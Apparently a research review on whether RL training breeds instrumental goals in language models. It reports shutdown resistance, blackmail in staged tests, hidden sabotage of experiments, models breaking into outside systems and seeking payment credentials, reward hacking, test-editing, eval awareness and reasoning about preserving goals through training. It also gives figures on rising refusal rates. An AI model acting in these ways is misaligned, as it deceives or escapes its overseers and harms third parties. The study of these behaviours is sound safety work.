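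Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often Olmo 3 remarks during a safety benchmark that someone may be evaluating it. The rate was about 1% in pre-training, rose sharply in SFT, collapsed in preference training and rose again in RL. In the 32B model, about three more weeks of RL roughly doubled it. The instrumental rate moved the opposite way in the last two stages, rising in preference training and falling by the end of RL. Models tend to look safer on benchmarks when they say they are being tested, so growing recognition could account for some of the decline. Alparslan and colleagues could check this by comparing checkpoints only on responses that don't mention a test.

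To check whether the wording of the prompts affected the scores, the researchers labelled 41 of the 76 scenarios as harmful in tone. Tone and two other features of the wording together explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so wording alone couldn't produce a trend across checkpoints, but a change during training in how the model reacts to suspicious wording could.

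The increase during preference training may come from the preference data. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) studied a sister model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and found that its safety-related values strengthened in SFT and weakened in preference training. The researchers could largely predict from the preference data, without training the model, how its values would change (rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes). If the same holds for the Think model, the jump from 25% to 38% reflects which answers people or other models had marked as better, and has little to do with what is useful for most goals.

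The 32B model also had a lower rate of instrumental responses at the end of RL than after SFT, but only those two stages were measured. It stopped giving instrumental responses in seventeen scenarios and started giving them in seven, a less lopsided split than in the smaller model. Its rate was higher than the smaller model's at both stages.

These results count against the simple expectation that RL makes any model more inclined towards convergent means. They test the argument from realised benefits less directly, because evading shutdown or running a second copy brought Olmo no reward when it was solving mathematics problems. A fairer test would involve a means that increases reward in nearly every training task.

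### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Doing what the grader rewards is a useful instrumental goal, but it is very hard to distinguish from doing what the developers intend because the two usually coincide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what the model believes about the grader.

Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because capable models may disbelieve an odd claim, or take it for a test and behave accordingly. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model the belief through further training on thousands of documents written by a language model. These documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, describe an imaginary world in which the grader gives higher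 marks to one style of Python code. They never describe an AI acting on this, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

One such belief isn't enough. If the model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, and starts to write more of them, it may have inferred that users like them too. Each set of documents therefore also describes a second party with the opposite taste, and the measurement has four steps:

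1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each writes comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. The researchers also used two other harmless style choices, single or double quotation marks and how a program handles errors. They set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

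To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training had not fully removed that tendency. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

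The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. Gaps that didn't involve the grader, such as the one between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The gap in the grader's favour grew strongly on short Python tasks, but on longer programming exercises it did not clearly increase against some rivals.

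In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
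|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. RL had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a second scenario, which put pressure on the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two conditions was again small early in RL and large late in RL. These tests come closer to measuring actual conduct than InstrumentalEval does, because the model makes the promise and then actually calls the forbidden tool, although the setting is artificial.

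Højmark and colleagues examined separately whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often, and concluded that neither explains the growth. The small gaps between other parties don't rule out these explanations, because a model with no preference between users and a European law would show no gap between them, however well it remembered what users wanted and what the law required.

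Other measurements of the same run show less change. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. The belief method may detect a dependence on the grader that the model doesn't express, or the growth it found may be specific to the tasks and beliefs the researchers chose.

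The study also does not establish whether the goal that grew during training was instrumental. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means of protecting something else, such as its present goals. Only the second would be an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense. The two kinds of model would behave differently if the grader lost its power to change them, but none of the tests included that condition.

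### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and reported that the effect did not appear. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- The model. OpenAI built o3 as a leading commercial system, and its developers have every reason to train such systems heavily on coding tasks, where cues about the grader are plentiful. Olmo 3 is a smaller research model, and a less capable model may have a vaguer idea of what a grader is.
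- The training before and around RL. The o3 run excluded safety training. Olmo 3 had been through SFT and preference training on general conversation before its RL began, which may have given it other habits for deciding whom to please.
- The way the beliefs were added. Højmark and colleagues retrained the whole of each o3 checkpoint, whereas vigji published adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps.

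Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor. Even Kimi K2.5, which had learned to edit its own tests, showed a gap of only 15 points. The most useful addition would be a version of Olmo 3 deliberately trained to please its grader. If the method found a large gap in that version and none in the ordinary model, the null result would be good evidence that the ordinary model isn't reward-seeking.

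The evidence for growth comes from a single RL run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence against it comes from two separate studies that did not find a lasting increase in Olmo 3, one of instrumental behaviour in general and the other of reward-seeking. Because both examined the same model family, they are less independent than two studies of different models would be. The results fit the view that growth depends on the training run, but they don't yet show which feature of the run matters.

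### Changing what training rewards

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment that changed only the reward, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, avoiding needless risk and protecting people's ability to decide for themselves. A language model then wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, each with criteria for a good response. In an engineering example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

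The researchers trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its RL data and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary RL. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, scheming and cheating on code, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly worse on three.

Two further experiments help to explain the result. In one, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, it scored 0.40 for avoiding the cheat, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary model. A trait rewarded in one field had therefore carried over to others, which is the kind of transfer that step 3 of the argument about learning agents requires.

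In the other experiment, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, whereas seven had improved when they rewarded the traits. This is the best evidence so far that the reward, rather than the conversations, decides which general traits RL spreads. However, the researchers rewarded those traits directly, while a convergent instrumental goal would have to spread because it helps to earn some other reward.

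Part of the improvement came from caution. The model rewarded for the traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of requests in everyday conversation, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't account for all of the improvement, because it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations among cases where both models answered.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested persistence by later training the models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the model rewarded for the traits lost 0.08 points, while the comparison model lost 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through RL. The researchers acknowledge that any long RL run might make existing behaviour harder to change, and the experiment can't separate this from an effect of the traits. If long RL does entrench behaviour in general, it would also entrench an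 unwanted instrumental goal.

In an outside replication, Samyani and Jozdien (2026, *Beneficial Trait RL*) reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, but got much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much and that newer models had less room to improve.

Rewards can also strengthen these traits. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* followed a 7B Olmo model through RL on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly on evaluations unrelated to the cheating, ranking among the most misaligned models in the study. Alparslan and colleagues found a decline in a model from the same family, which suggests that the direction of change depends heavily on the tasks and graders and that models in this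 family can still become misaligned.

### From a more common trait to a dominant one

None of these studies measures dominance, or how much of a model's behaviour a goal governs. An instrumental rate of 46% means the judge found instrumental behaviour in 35 of 76 scenarios written to provoke it. If one in a thousand of the tasks people give the model were like these scenarios, and it responded the same way, the behaviour would appear in less than 0.05% of its work.

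The belief method comes closer, because it puts two parties in conflict and records which one the model follows. But such conflicts may be rare in practice. When the grader, the user and the developer all want a working program, a 78-point gap in a test of broken promises doesn't show which of them the model is trying to satisfy. The o3 checkpoints could have become much more responsive to the grader while most of their decisions still depended on ordinary programming skill.

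To measure dominance, researchers would need to give every checkpoint a large sample of ordinary tasks, with small changes that test one motive at a time. For example, a tenth of the tasks could offer extra computing time that is useless, and another tenth could include tests with a mistake that a model trying to please the user would point out. Researchers could then track how the share of actions explained by each motive changes over the training run. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition framework could help identify which training pressures caused the change.

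## What AI agents do in staged tests and real incidents

Tests of finished models have turned up more alarming behaviour than the checkpoint studies did, including sabotage and blackmail, but they rarely show how training produced it. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions:

- A reinforced instrumental goal. RL strengthened something like staying in operation because it led to reward. The behaviour should grow during RL and appear even where it doesn't help with the task.
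- Single-minded task completion. The model removes whatever stands between it and its current task. It should ignore a shutdown that comes after the task is done.
- Imitation of human text. The model continues a familiar kind of story. The behaviour should depend on names and dramatic details, and should be present before RL begins.
- Unclear instructions. The model misjudges what people want and should stop once they spell it out.

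One case can have several of these causes. RL may also have strengthened the agent's tendency to pursue its task single-mindedly. If so, training is responsible for the behavior, even though survival and resources never became lasting goals.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. By Thorstad's account, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. DIGIT reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes prevented the shutdown even when the prompt told it to allow one. Palisade suspected that RL on maths and coding problems was the cause. This is plausible because such training rewards a model for finishing problems despite obstacles. However, Palisade tested finished models, so it could not see whether resistance had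 grown during RL.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a simpler explanation for the shutdown resistance in Palisade's set-up. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

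Unclear instructions explain Gemini's behaviour well, but not every model's. Palisade tested clearer prompts on other models, the strongest of which said that they must allow shutdown and that this took priority over every other instruction. Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. In February 2026, Palisade demonstrated shutdown resistance on a robot, and in simulated trials explicit instructions again reduced it without eliminating it.

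In the discussion of DeepMind's analysis, one participant distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it can. The narrow kind is enough to explain Palisade's results. Another participant replied that the same logic would lead a model with any goal to protect itself, and suggested testing a goal that researchers had trained into the model instead of one written in the prompt.

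Both points are sound. Bostrom's thesis predicts the narrow behaviour, so the experiments support the idea that agents will act on a convergent reason when they see one. They don't show that reward has made survival a lasting goal. Sending the shutdown notice after the last problem would help to distinguish these two possibilities, because a model whose only goal was to finish its task would have no reason to resist.

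Resistance was also far from universal. Thorstad argues that most results for twelve of the thirteen models count against widespread shutdown resistance. He adds that a model that resists in some situations might not resist if that would lead to catastrophe.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests staged by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the best-known scenario, a model at a fictional company read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and emails revealing that an executive was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail and similar misconduct at rates of up to 96%. Other developers' models behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

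Small changes to the prompt made a great difference to this behaviour, even though it looks like a textbook case of self-preservation. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a test in which the behaviour seemed to depend on a single line about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Other tests are similarly sensitive. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 was deceptive in 3.4% of runs of one test when the prompt stated its goal mildly, and in 21% when the prompt stressed it. Fortune (2026) reported a Google DeepMind finding that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language, which hardly ever appears in the prompts businesses use. If the models had a general drive to survive, their behaviour should depend less on how strongly the task is worded.

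Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated where the blackmail came from. Safety training might have encouraged it by mistake, or training for other abilities might have carried over badly. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, for several reasons:

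- Nearly all of the relevant safety training consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools to act with.
- In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a drama and to act as AIs in fiction often do.
- Further training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
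- Alignment improved during RL, even in the model that had not seen the extra documents.

The drop in blackmail during RL is especially informative, because blackmail should have become more common if reward had been reinforcing self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* includes a more cautious company statement that this later training made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Either result is evidence against RL as the source. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them, so they are only indirect evidence for the same conclusion about Opus 4.

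The behaviour was also easy to train away. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which a person, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger built from scenarios like those in the test. Training on such a different situation would probably not have removed a deeply entrenched goal so easily. Still, a low blackmail rate may not mean that a model behaves well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

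In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, a model runs experiments at an AI company, and the project leader overrules its objection to a procedure that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, although each interfered openly at least twice.

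Single-minded task completion can't explain this, because a model intent on its task would have run the experiment. Self-preservation doesn't fit well either, since the models were protecting something other than themselves. A University of California study found a similar pattern, in which models sabotaged the shutdown of *other* models although no prompt stressed a goal. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be following patterns in human data, where people protect their relatives and even strangers. Under Bostrom's argument, an agent has reason to protect another agent only if doing so serves its own goal.

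These rates can't be used to rank models. A model that never hides its interference in 20 runs could still hide it up to about 16% of the time over many more runs. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario largely with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another version might have produced higher rates in other models. Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 recognised a version of Anthropic's test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so 17% of the time.

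Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was a means to getting the code accepted, but it is also what an angry person might post online. Without the model's training history, nobody can say how much the agent was pursuing its goal and how much it was imitating people.

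### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

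Anthropic found two faults, recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that would have given it a reason to stop. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package that it expected its target to install. Publishing required an account, and the account required an email address, so the model looked for a phone number to register an address. A phone number cost money, so it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

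Money is the standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, and Mythos 5 looked for it without anyone suggesting it, but only to make one purchase. Anthropic's timeline describes the search as brief and lists no other in the remaining 1,300 or so actions. Mythos 5 stopped looking for money when another route became available, whereas the agent that hoarded keys kept collecting them after they had become useless. This difference suggests that Mythos 5 planned the search on the spot, which requires no earlier training that rewarded getting money.

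It was much harder to get the model to drop the plan itself. Anthropic replayed parts of the record with changes and let the model continue. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns in between. No weights changed during the run, so the plan persisted because of the model's own recent work, not further reinforcement. Something similar might explain an odd result in Palisade's experiments, where models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown if it was in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message.

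The prompt also contributed, because it was wrong about the internet and did not specify which systems were in scope, but this can't be the whole explanation. At one point in the replay, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

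Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told the answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise, so the absence of concealment needs qualifying.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment. An early version of Opus 4.6 lost access to its target and tried eight times to abort the task, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to keep operating.

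Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's training. Mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in RL to 2.0% late in RL, so reward was not obviously reinforcing it. The company found no single root cause, but it now considers it a mistake to have left a few tasks out of the final training. A legitimate obstacle made these tasks impossible, and they rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. As with the surplus keys, an agent seems to learn when to stop only if its training includes cases where carrying on earns no reward.

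Anthropic suspects that recklessness comes from reward hacking, which means using tricks to earn reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that were open to such tricks. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to succeed. In simulations, it attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. In a later simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

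Among these observations, this is the clearest case of RL producing a general readiness to overstep limits. The pursuit of task success and high scores is what spread, as Mallen's behavioral selection model would suggest. The experiment did not show survival or resources becoming ends in themselves.

Anthropic also tested how its models would act in simulations with similar temptations:

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its closed test environment in other coding work |
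|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model in both tests, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the test environment more often. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises but never tried to leave the test environment in other work. A single general drive would not produce such different results. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. In the hacking exercises, the newest models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

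Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. Access to data and computers is useful for many goals, but in most of these cases Claude was working around a restriction when it should have stopped. A single-minded focus on finishing the task explains this behaviour without assuming that Claude had any lasting wish for access.

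### Reasoning about training itself

Reward does little to reinforce goal preservation unless a model works out that its behaviour in training affects how it will behave later. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

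The model appeared to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could lead a model to preserve bad goals, which would be an example of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during RL, when the model reasoned at length about how its work would be graded. OpenAI has described similarly elaborate reasoning in one of its own models by the end of RL aimed at capabilities. A model that has often reasoned about what a grader wants could easily start to reason about what the resulting update will do. If so, RL would have produced a form of goal preservation as a by-product of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking grew in OpenAI's o3 but not measurably in Olmo 3. However, the guess is based on transcripts of the finished model, which may instead be imitating the many discussions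 researchers have posted online about models that protect their goals from training. Checkpoints from GLM-5.3's training would show whether reward-seeking or goal preservation came first.

OpenAI reported similar reasoning in an internal model during RL. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce but went ahead anyway. In other cases it requested that outputs be excluded from training, or that an attempt receive a negative reward.

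These examples show that such reasoning can occur during training, where it could affect what a model becomes, but they don't show that RL made it more common. RL could make it more common if it mostly accompanies rewarded answers, even when it has no effect on the outcome. Simple reward-seeking doesn't easily explain the requests for a negative reward.

### How far agents differ

In Anthropic's simulated coding work, no model could finish its task without probing or breaking the boundary of the test environment, so trying to leave was useful to all of them. The share of runs in which they tried ranged from 0% for Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic trained both. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which allows other goals to outweigh a convergent reason. But knowing that leaving was useful would not have been enough to predict whether a given model would try it in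 most runs or in none.

Greater capability also didn't make models more likely to try to leave. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of these models, was the only one that never tried. This can't be because it was skilled enough to solve the tasks honestly, since they had no honest solution. Anthropic believes its newer models benefited from its efforts to remove exploitable tasks from training.
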